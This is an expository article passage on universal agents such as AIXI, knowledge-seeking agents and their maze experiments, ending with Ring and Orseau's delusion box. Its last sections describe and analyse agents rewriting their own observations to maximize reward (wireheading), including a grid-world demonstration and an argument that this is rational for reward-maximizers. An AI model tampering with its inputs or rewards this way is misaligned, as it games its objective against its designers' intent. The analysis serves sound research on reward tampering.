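# Knowledge-seeking and other universal agents: do they show that final goals can differ?

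## Universal agents, utility functions and final goals

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker. It starts with no information about its environment, gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected utility. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the best-known example, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI maximizes the total reward it expects to receive. Other researchers have kept AIXI's methods of learning and planning but made the agent maximize something else, such as correct predictions, success at reaching a set goal, or knowledge of the environment. The resulting agents behave very differently from AIXI and from one another.

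Universal agents are philosophically interesting because they seem to support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. How much they support it depends on what changes when a theorist turns one universal agent into another, so the definitions come first.

### Actions, percepts and histories

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter describes an agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment reads it and returns a percept, which is whatever the agent receives in that cycle. For a robot, an action might be moving a limb and a percept might be a camera image. In some models, including AIXI, the percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a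 loss and 0 at every other moment.

The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that fixes the next action for every possible history, and for most theoretical purposes the agent is its policy.

The environment is a program that takes actions as input and outputs percepts. It must be computable but can otherwise be almost anything. A percept may depend on everything that came before it, so the environment can contain traps, slow processes or other learners. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard machine learning frameworks assume much more, for instance that the rules of the environment stay the same over time. It adds that if a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate every physical process, then the class of computable environments includes every environment that could physically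 exist. The agent never has access to the program, so it cannot distinguish two programs that would have returned the same percepts to its actions so far.

This setup assumes that the agent does its computing outside the environment, where nothing in the environment can reach it. That is plainly false of real machines, because any agent that people program will run on a computer that is part of the world. Laurent Orseau, who helped develop several of the variants, made this point in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, and called the setup dualist.

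### The Solomonoff prior

Before it observes anything, the agent needs a prior, written ρ, which assigns a weight to each possible environment. AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences. An environment program n bits long has a weight of 2^−n, which is the chance that n tosses of a fair coin spell out exactly that program. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. Short programs, which represent simple environments, get the most weight, but every program's weight is above zero.

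When a new percept arrives, the agent learns by discarding every program that would have output something else. The remaining programs keep their weights. Let ρ(h) be the total weight of the programs consistent with the history h, meaning those that would have output exactly the percepts in h if they had read the actions in h. If the agent now takes action a, the probability it assigns to the observation o is ρ(o | ha), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose next output is o. Noisy worlds need no separate treatment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

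This works very well for pure prediction. Solomonoff proved that if a sequence of bits is drawn from any computable distribution μ, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have a finite expected sum, even over infinitely many steps. The sum is at most about 0.35 times K(μ), plus a constant, where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Since the sum is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero.

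Agents that act have weaker guarantees. Hutter's 2003 article gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, a first action of 1 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and a first action of 0 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Any policy ends up in hell in one of the two worlds, however intelligent the agent is, because the evidence arrives after the decision. The prior can also cause trouble because it depends on program length, which varies with the programming language. Changing the language alters lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts the result that AIXI can stick to a mediocre policy forever under a badly chosen universal prior. "Universal" thus refers to the range of worlds the agent takes into account and doesn't imply that it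 will succeed in each of them.

### The agent template

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put the whole family into three lines. Write |h| for the number of steps in the history h, ha for that history followed by the action a, and hao for the same followed by the observation o. Then:

(1) next action = the a that maximizes vₜ(ha)

(2) vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

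(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Here v stands for value and t for the step at which the agent is deciding. The calculation covers possible futures, but t stays fixed.

In line (1), the agent takes the action with the highest value. The agent cannot tell which observation will follow an action, so line (2) defines the action's value as an average over all possible observations, each weighted by its probability under ρ. Line (3) defines the value of the resulting history as its utility u, multiplied by a weight w for how much that step counts, plus the value of the best next action. Finding that action means returning to line (2), and so on until the weights run out. The computation alternates between picking a maximum and taking an average, much as a chess program alternates between its own best move and the opponent's reply.

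Suppose, for example, that three environment programs are consistent with the history so far, one of 10 bits and two of 11 bits. The 10-bit program has 1/2 of their combined weight, and each 11-bit program has 1/4. The agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.6 in all three programs. Going right gives 1 every time in the 10-bit program and 0 every time in the other two. Let utility equal reward.

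If only the next step counts, left is worth 0.6 and right is worth 0.5, so the agent goes left. If two steps count equally, going left first is worth 1.2, because it rules out nothing and left is still the better choice at the second step. Going right first gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. The 10-bit program must then be the true one, so the agent goes right again for a total of 2. With probability 1/2 the reward is 0, and the agent switches to left for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.3, so the agent goes right first. The maximum in line (3) is inside the average in line (2), so the value of an action includes the value of the better-informed choices it makes possible later. Genewein and colleagues describe the same effect in AIXI, which explores without any bonus for novelty, as far as exploring is likely to increase its reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

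Apart from the lists of possible actions and observations, the template has three replaceable parts.

The utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain that it rates histories rather than states of the world because the agent cannot observe the world's state directly and must infer it from percepts.

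The horizon function w sets how much each future step counts. It might be 1 for the next m steps and 0 after that, or it might halve with every step. As the example shows, changing only the horizon function can reverse a decision.

The prior ρ can assign any weights to programs, not just Solomonoff's. But if it gives an environment zero weight, the agent can never learn that it is in that environment.

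If only u changes in the example, from the reward r to 1 − r, the three programs keep their shares and the search stays the same. With a one-step lookahead, left is now worth 0.4 and right 0.5, so the agent with the new u goes right instead of left.

### AIXI as one setting of the template

AIXI is the template with u(h) set to the reward in the latest percept and ρ set to the Solomonoff prior. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, the recursion unrolls into the single line that Hutter's 2012 survey gives, here slightly compressed:

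aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The maxima run over the actions from step k to step m, and the alternating sums run over the percepts in those steps. The last sum runs over every program q, of length ℓ(q), that reads the agent's actions and outputs both these percepts and the ones already received.

Hutter has argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this weighted average into a numerical measure of machine intelligence, on which AIXI gets the top score by construction.

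That measure and AIXI both count only reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the standard theory models only agents that maximize an external reward signal. They think the earlier template suggests a wide class of utility functions but does not develop it rigorously. They develop the mathematics and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Roughly, continuity means that longer opening stretches of a history determine its final utility more and more precisely.

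The continuity condition allows a very wide range of utility functions, but not all of them. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. Waiting one more step always earns slightly more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so there is no best policy. However long the agent has waited, its final utility could still be 0 or nearly 1, so the utility function is not continuous.

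Researchers have given universal agents several different utility functions. The knowledge-seeking agent, which Orseau proposed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), is probably the furthest from AIXI. It needs no teacher to hand out rewards, and its utility rises as it rules out environments. Aslanides and colleagues implemented approximations of these agents, and they stress that even in the code the knowledge-seekers differ from the reward-maximizer only in their utility functions.

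### Why theorists study agents that nobody can build

No computer can run AIXI, because computing ρ exactly requires determining whether each program will ever produce its next output, and no general procedure can do that.

Incomputability comes in degrees. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it is as close as one likes to the right one, even though nobody can tell when that has happened. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit computable, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the standard version with an infinite horizon is not. One obstacle is detecting when two actions have exactly equal values, which is hard even though either action would do. The other is the usual definition of value over an infinite future, which conditions on the agent's surviving forever. The problem becomes limit computable if value is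 defined differently and the agent only has to come within some small margin ε of the optimum.

Changing the utility function does not seem to alter this picture much. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that two kinds of finite-horizon knowledge-seeking agent also have nearly optimal versions that are limit computable. Their exact versions have the same upper bound on difficulty that Leike and Hutter give for AIXI with a finite lifetime.

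Theorists accept these drawbacks because the idealization is useful. Ring and Orseau observe that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee helps in working out the limits of computable ones. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines without explaining how to build a modern one. Cruder approximations can be run, and one learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. But approximations don't help with questions about goals, because a real system that does something odd may simply have learned or planned badly. Two universal agents with the same prior, horizon and history can differ only because of their utility functions (or, trivially, because of how they break ties).

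### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates the difference with survival. An agent may place no value on its own survival and still have reason to survive, because it can then keep working toward what it does value. The left-or-right example also contains an instrumental goal. The agent that goes right first gains information, which matters only because it leads to more reward at the second step. A knowledge-seeking agent would presumably also go right, but for the information itself.

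Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. His examples include an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not wisdom or sensitivity to moral reasons. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom says that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. He also allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently desires to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

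Whether goals and intelligence are independent depends on how intelligence is defined. Legg and Hutter measure it as the capacity to collect reward, so an agent that maximizes 1 − r would score as remarkably unintelligent, and its intelligence would depend on its goal. On Bostrom's notion, the same agent is as intelligent as AIXI because it predicts and plans in exactly the same way.

The template looks like evidence for the thesis because it separates an agent's goal from its abilities. The agent's skill at prediction comes from ρ, its skill at planning comes from the alternation of maxima and averages, and u defines its goal. New percepts eliminate programs, but nothing in the three equations lets them alter u, so the agent can learn everything about its environment and still have its original utility function. Bostrom mentions David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without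 some desire. The thesis does not depend on that view, but a universal agent fits it almost perfectly. Bostrom adds that an agent may count as having a motivation only if the motivation is integrated with the way it makes decisions. The function u meets this condition because the value of every action depends on it. If u can be nearly any function, then nearly any final goal seems compatible with the highest level of intelligence. Stuart Armstrong has made an argument of this kind at length.

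The step from "utility function" to "final goal" needs examining, because the function u rates histories, and a history contains only the agent's own actions and percepts. Someone who wants to reach the top of a mountain wants something about the mountain, and would not be content with a convincing film of the view. It is not obvious that any choice of u can make an agent want something about the world in this way. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to the subject, holds that agents with a free utility function can in principle care about objective states of the world, so long as they do not delude themselves. Ring and Orseau, however, conclude that all of their four agents except the knowledge-seeking one are interested "only in some inner value" and not in the environment as such.

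An agent that maximizes r and one that maximizes 1 − r illustrate the difficulty. They act differently on the same evidence, which is ordinarily a good reason to attribute different goals to them. Yet both respond to the same incoming number and differ only in whether they try to raise or lower it. It is therefore unclear whether changing the utility function changes an agent's final goal or only how it scores its inputs. If it changes the final goal, AIXI and its variants are equally capable agents with different final goals, which are possible according to the orthogonality thesis. If it changes only the scoring, they all pursue a high number calculated from what they perceive, and they support only the narrower claim that the same intelligence can serve many different scoring rules.

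## Three ways to seek knowledge: square, Shannon and information gain

AIXI and the agent that maximizes 1 − r both depend on a reward from outside, so somebody has to decide what to reward. Orseau calls that person the "teacher", and in 2011 he argued that an agent with a teacher is not fully autonomous. In 2014 he added that this dependence arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

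Orseau also objected that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behavior. An agent that maximizes reward has to divide its time between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones, and it may stop looking too early. He therefore made exploration the new agent's whole goal. For a knowledge-seeker, as he told Muehlhauser, exploration is exploitation, so it doesn't have to divide its time between the two. He placed this agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which learns but never acts.

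Orseau and his colleagues defined three knowledge-seeking agents that measure knowledge differently, so they can choose different actions even with the same class of environments and prior. Aslanides is therefore only partly right that rewards are arbitrary, whereas knowledge is an objective quantity once somebody has chosen a class of environments and a prior.

### The square agent

The simplest definition is u(h) = −ρ(h). In a class of deterministic environments, ρ(h) falls whenever a percept rules out an environment, so the agent's utility rises. Adding 1 to every utility puts them in the template's range of 0 to 1 without changing any decision. The utility is then 1 − ρ(h), the total weight of the environments ruled out so far.

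The name comes from the expected utility. Suppose that only the last step of the agent's horizon counts, that the agent has not observed anything yet, and that it is considering some policy. Then ρ(h) is also the probability, according to the agent, that the policy will lead to the history h. Each history contributes its probability times its utility, which is ρ(h) times −ρ(h), so the total over all possible histories is

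expected utility = −Σ ρ(h)²

An agent that already has a history h₀ has to divide each probability by ρ(h₀), because only the environments consistent with h₀ are still possible. This multiplies the sum by the same constant for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

When the environments are deterministic, 1 − Σρ(h)² is the probability that two environments drawn at random according to their weights would give the agent different histories. The square KSA therefore chooses the experiment most likely to distinguish between two randomly drawn environments.

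### The Shannon agent

The Shannon KSA has the utility function u(h) = −log ρ(h). Weighting each utility by its probability, as before, gives

expected utility = −Σ ρ(h) log ρ(h)

This is the Shannon entropy of the agent's possible histories, the standard measure of how uncertain an outcome is. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is sure to happen has an entropy of 0.

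The logarithm changes how much each elimination counts. Whenever the surviving weight halves, the Shannon utility goes up by 1 bit, whether the weight falls from 1 to 1/2 or from 1/512 to 1/1024. The square utility goes up by 1/2 in the first case and by about 0.001 in the second. Logarithms also turn products into sums, so the Shannon utility of a long history is the sum of the surprises at each step.

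Aslanides notes that the two functions are close, apart from a constant, for percepts with probability of at least 1/2, but diverge for rare ones. As a percept's probability approaches 0, its square utility levels off while its Shannon utility grows without limit. The Shannon KSA thus breaks the template's rule that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which causes problems when programming it. He also considers the Shannon KSA closely related to "curiosity learning", Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal for an agent that gets utility from finding better ways to compress its data.

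### The information-gain agent

Under both definitions, every improbable percept is valuable. Orseau admitted to Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. He thought it fair to call this self-delusion, although it could also be called an unusual preference.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proposed the KL-KSA, an agent without this weakness. It works with any countable class of stochastic environments, which give each possible observation a probability instead of fixing a single one. They focused on the class of all computable stochastic environments, with a prior modeled on Solomonoff's.

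Each environment ν gives the observation o a probability ν(o) and has a current share s(ν) of the agent's total weight. The agent's prediction is the weighted average ρ(o) = Σ s(ν) ν(o). After observing o, the agent updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each share by ν(o)/ρ(o). This discards deterministic environments that predicted wrongly. A stochastic environment usually remains, with a larger or smaller share.

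The KL-KSA's utility is the information gain, the amount by which a percept reduces the entropy of these shares:

u = Ent(s before the percept) − Ent(s after the percept), where Ent(s) = −Σ s(ν) log s(ν)

The entropy here measures the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. The Shannon KSA's entropy measures its uncertainty about what it will observe next. The two are connected. Bayes' rule changes the logarithm of each share by log(ν(o)/ρ(o)), and averaging this change over all environments and observations gives the expected information gain:

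Σ s(ν) KL(ν‖ρ), where KL(ν‖ρ) = Σ ν(o) log(ν(o)/ρ(o))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ν's predictions are from the agent's averaged prediction. An action is informative if the environments disagree with their own average about what will happen. Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives a more revealing form:

expected information gain = Ent(ρ) − Σ s(ν) Ent(ν)

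The first term is the Shannon KSA's score for the same action, which measures the total uncertainty about the next percept. The KL-KSA subtracts the second term, the average uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. If every environment in the class is deterministic, the second term is zero, and the two agents agree on the value of every action.

The two agents can still assign different utilities to a single percept. Suppose four deterministic hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a test reveals only whether the most likely one is true. If it is false, three equally likely hypotheses remain, and the entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.58 bits. The KL-KSA's utility for that percept is −0.23, because the agent is now less certain. The Shannon KSA's utility is 1.74, because the percept was surprising. The test's expected utility is 0.88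 bits for both agents.

### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent is in a room with a box, a drawer and a detuned television, and only its next percept counts. Action A opens the box, which contains a red ball or a blue one with equal probability. Action B opens the drawer, which contains a key with probability 0.7 and a coin, a ring or a button with probability 0.1 each. Action C turns on the television, which shows one of eight random patterns.

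The agent has eight hypotheses, one for each combination of ball and object. Each hypothesis fixes what A and B will reveal, but under all eight, every pattern in C has a probability of 1/8.

| Action | Square score (1 − Σp²) | Shannon score (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two equally likely outcomes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
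| C: eight-way noise | 0.875 | 3.00 | 0 |

If the television is broken, the square KSA opens the box and the Shannon KSA opens the drawer. They disagree because the Shannon measure gives more weight to the drawer's rare contents. There is a 30 percent chance that the drawer contains something other than the key, and each of those outcomes has a square utility of 0.9 and a Shannon utility of 3.32 bits. Together they supply a little over half of the drawer's square score and nearly three quarters of its Shannon score. The agents have the same evidence and beliefs, and both are trying to rule out hypotheses, but nothing about the room determines which measure is right. The disagreement only matters when time is short, because with two steps available, both agents would open the box and the drawer and be indifferent about the order.

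If the television works, the square and Shannon agents both turn it on and keep watching, because each new pattern is as unpredictable as the last, while the box and the drawer provide no new information after one look. The KL-KSA opens the drawer and then the box, for a total gain of 2.36 bits. After that, every action is worth 0 to it, including watching television.

The KL-KSA ignores the television only because its hypotheses describe the patterns as random. Suppose the agent instead had 64 deterministic hypotheses, each of which also specified the next pattern. Its predictions would be the same, and so would the square and Shannon scores, which depend only on those predictions. But C would eliminate seven eighths of the hypotheses, an information gain of 3 bits, so the KL-KSA would watch television too. This is why Orseau and colleagues needed a class of stochastic environments as well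 as a new utility function. A noisy world and a mixture of deterministic ones can give the same predictions, but the KL-KSA behaves differently depending on which description it starts from.

### What the agents are certain to learn

The main theorems concern asymptotic optimality, which compares an agent with one that knows the true environment from the start. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the difference between its policy's value and the best possible value shrinks to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time shrinks to 0 with probability 1.

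Orseau proved in 2011 that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Aslanides states the result for the square and Shannon agents, each judged by its own utility function, but only for deterministic environments. The television example shows that this restriction is necessary. The corresponding theorem for the KL-KSA also covers stochastic environments.

AIXI has no such guarantee. In some computable environment, it stops exploring too soon, and from some point on its policy is always worth 1/2 less than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows, but in general does not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. The KL-KSA does learn to predict the results of actions it does not take.

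Even so, the KL-KSA may never identify the true environment. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, no observation can distinguish it from the hypothesis that they will stay green, and once that Tuesday has passed, the same problem arises with a later date. In a rich class of environments, some hypotheses will remain however much evidence the agent gathers, so the entropy of its beliefs need not reach 0.

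Asymptotic optimality is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because once an agent has fallen into an inescapable trap, no other policy can do better than its own. Aslanides therefore advises treating the criterion with some skepticism.

Because the KL-KSA explores so well, Tor Lattimore used it as a component of an agent called BayesExp. BayesExp normally maximizes reward, as AIXI does, but when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it follows the KL-KSA's policy for a while. The threshold falls over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal at collecting reward, provided that its horizon does not grow too fast, and the share of its time that it spends exploring shrinks toward 0. The agent as a whole seeks information only to avoid settling for a policy that earns too little reward.

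### Traps and worlds that end

Orseau told Muehlhauser that seeking knowledge is different from trying to predict all future observations. An agent with the second goal could jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, because its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to being in that trap. Only one outcome is possible at every step there, so its probability is 1, and the square score, the Shannon score and the information gain are all 0.

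Orseau and colleagues show that the KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It does so because being trapped would prevent it from gaining other information. Suppose the room contains only the drawer from the example and a hatch. The agent puts half its weight on hypotheses in which the hatch leads to a dark cell with no way out, and half on hypotheses in which it opens onto an ordinary cupboard. The agent has two steps. Trying the hatch first yields 1 bit, but then the agent can open the drawer only half the time, so the expected total is 1.68 bits. Opening the drawer first and then trying the hatch yields 2.36 bits.

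The KL-KSA therefore leaves the hatch until last. Once it has opened the drawer, the hatch offers the only information left, so the agent tries it despite the even chance of being shut in the cell forever. The square and Shannon agents would prefer the cell to anywhere else in the building if it contained a detuned television.

An environment can also end, because some programs in the Solomonoff prior stop or run forever without producing another percept. The agent's probabilities for the next percept then add up to less than 1, and Leike and Hutter show that this can mislead an agent that maximizes entropy. Their example has two equally weighted environments and two actions, α and β. After α, one environment outputs 0 with probability 0.1, the other outputs 1 with probability 0.1, and each otherwise ends. After β, both environments output 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end, so only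 α can reveal which environment is the true one.

The agent assigns each of α's two percepts a probability of 0.05, so the entropy formula gives −2 × 0.05 × log 0.05, or about 0.432 bits. β's only percept has a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives −0.5 × log 0.5, or 0.5 bits. The agent chooses β and learns nothing, because the missing probability, which represents the chance that the world ends, raises β's score without adding anything to learn.

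Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this. Then α has two equally likely percepts and is worth 1 bit, while β has one certain percept and is worth 0. Leike and Hutter include this rescaling in their definitions of the Shannon and information-gain agents. Without it, even a deterministic world with a chance of ending can mislead an entropy-seeking agent.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

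Orseau and colleagues ran various toy experiments in 2013, in which the KL-KSA behaved as the theory predicted. The most detailed comparison of all three agents is in Aslanides's thesis, which reports the scores, and in the survey he wrote with Leike and Hutter.

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of the agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. An agent can move in four directions or stand still, and at each step it detects only which neighboring tiles are walls, along with any reward. One tile is a dispenser, which looks like an empty tile but gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. The knowledge-seekers don't value the reward itself, but it is part of the percept, so it counts as evidence. Each agent looked six steps ahead and estimated the value of its actions from 600 simulated futures per move. The score was the percentage of reachable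 tiles the agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

The experimenters gave the agents two different sets of hypotheses. In the "known maze" model, the agent knows the layout and is uncertain only about which tile is the dispenser. In the "independent tiles" model, it has to learn what each tile is separately, and finding one dispenser tells it nothing about the rest. Aslanides reports these means, with one standard deviation on either side:

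| Agent | Known maze | Independent tiles |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The KL-KSA explored the most under both models, but its lead in the known maze is weak evidence that it is better at seeking knowledge. In that model, an agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The dispenser remains unpredictable, with an entropy of about 0.81 bits per step, so the square and Shannon agents stay there and watch whether it dispenses a reward. For the KL-KSA, every action now has a value of 0. It breaks ties at random, so it wanders and visits new tiles by accident. The standard deviations are large because an agent that happens to find the dispenser early also stops exploring on purpose early.

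The independent-tiles model is a better test because the agents still have plenty to learn after finding the dispenser. On average, the KL-KSA had visited more than 90 percent of the maze after 100 steps. In one run it found the dispenser at around step 72, left it, and went on to visit every reachable tile. Even at step 200 it could still gain a little information by revisiting tiles, because a few visits without a reward do not prove that a tile never gives one.

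The 14-point difference between the square and Shannon agents under this model probably comes more from the software than from the two measures of knowledge. The planning algorithm needs a value for the highest utility an agent could receive, but the Shannon KSA's utility has no maximum, so the programmers had to make one up. Aslanides thinks this led the agent to seek ever less probable percepts. A practical drawback of the KL-KSA is that it has to compute the entropy of all its beliefs at every simulated step, so with an explicit list of hypotheses its planning time grows with the square of their number.

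Aslanides also put Orseau's television into the maze, as a tile that produces random percepts next to the starting point. The tile had so many possible percepts that each one was less probable than anything the agents expected to find elsewhere. The square and Shannon agents watched the tile and stopped exploring, while the KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

The strangest result was that, in the known maze, the square and Shannon agents collected more reward on average than an approximation of AIXI whose only aim was to collect reward. All three had the same prior, horizon and number of simulations. The dispenser was the only lasting source of noise and also the only source of reward, so seeking noise led the agents to the reward. This explains why they did well, but not why they did better than the reward-maximizer. Aslanides considered a bug in the planner and the possibility that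 noise is easier to find by simulation than reward, but thought both implausible. Giving the reward-maximizer 2,000 simulations per move made little difference. The six-step lookahead may be part of the answer, because the best plan for the next six steps need not be the best one for 200, but Aslanides left the result unexplained.

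## Four objectives and the power to rewrite one's inputs

In the maze, agents with different objectives had reason to go to the same tile. Ring and Orseau devised a thought experiment in which the objectives lead to different behavior. They let four universal agents rewrite their own observations before receiving them. They argued that agents seeking reward, a set goal or correct predictions would do so, but that an agent seeking knowledge mostly would not.

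### The four agents

The agents share the template and the prior but have different utility and horizon functions. In the table, m is a fixed number of steps.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each with half the weight of the one before |
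| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step that is m steps ahead |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the Solomonoff prior.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations pass a test its designer chose. For example, the designer of a robot that delivers a parcel to an office might count the goal as reached when three successive camera images show the office door, the desk, and the parcel on the desk. The agent can reach the goal only once, and every step of delay halves the value of reaching it, so the agent looks for the quickest way.

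The prediction-seeking agent predicts whichever observation has the highest probability under ρ. Solomonoff induction does the same with any sequence it receives, but this agent also acts, so it can improve its score by going where observations are easy to predict, such as in front of a blank wall. If its horizon is long, it may first accept some wrong predictions to find such a place.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the square KSA. Only one future step counts because −ρ(h) already reflects everything the agent has learned by then. If every step counted, the agent would get repeated credit for an early discovery.

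Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes the knowledge-seeking agent as essentially the opposite of the prediction-seeking one, which is usually right. Given a choice between watching a lamp that is always on and watching a fair coin toss, the prediction-seeker chooses the lamp, which it can always predict, and the knowledge-seeker chooses the coin. But the two agents sometimes make the same choice, because the prediction-seeker cares only about whether its best guess is right, while the knowledge-seeker's square score depends on all the probabilities. Suppose one experiment has two equally likely outcomes, and another has one outcome with probability 0.55 and nine with probability 0.05 each. The chance of a correct prediction is 0.5 in the first and 0.55 in the second, and the square scores are 0.5 and 0.675. If only the next step counts, both agents choose the second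 experiment.

### The delusion box

Utility functions often have unintended shortcuts. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The rewards are meant to make it explore, but it soon discovers that the best strategy is to drive in circles. They expect that an intelligent agent in the real world will also find shortcuts through its own sensors, because it will have much control over its immediate surroundings.

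The delusion box is their model of this. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a box that stands between it and the agent. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a program d, which goes to the box. The inner environment returns an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. The inner environment cannot access the program. The delivery robot could therefore stand in a corridor and have the box replace each camera image with a picture of the parcel on the desk.

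The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. An environment with a delusion box is one of many in its prior, and it has to learn from experience that some of its actions determine what it observes. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to a box existing. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their arguments require.

Using the box does not change the agent's utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs, and puts the delusion box in the second category. Despite the box's name, the agent need not have any false beliefs. An agent that sets its own reward to 1 correctly predicts that it will receive 1, and it may know exactly where that reward comes from. It succeeds by its own utility function,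 even though the result is not what the designer wanted.

### Three agents that use the box

The reward-seeker's case is the simplest, because it can program the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. The only question is how sure it has to be that the box exists. If it tries to use the box, its average reward per step is at least P(DB), even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box in a world that has one. If it doesn't try, its average is at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)), even if worlds without a box always give the maximum reward. Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

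P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. At a probability of 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7 per step and not using it at most 0.65.

Both assumptions make using the box look less rewarding than it may be, so the agent may well start using it sooner. If worlds without a box also gave an average reward of 0.5, and trying to use a nonexistent box didn't reduce that reward, any nonzero probability that a box exists would be enough reason to try it, unless the agent already expected the maximum reward.

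Rats behaved similarly in a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, pressing a bar to send current into the reward centers of their own brains. Researchers call the equivalent behavior in machines wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the analogy precise for reward-seeking agents. Other agents have no reward signal, so for them the delusion box only extends the idea of wireheading.

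Aslanides built a small demonstration of wireheading in a grid world. One tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later percept contains the largest reward the software can safely represent, around 10^16, which is far more than any ordinary reward in the grid. He considers wireheading almost by definition the most rational course for a reward-maximizing agent.

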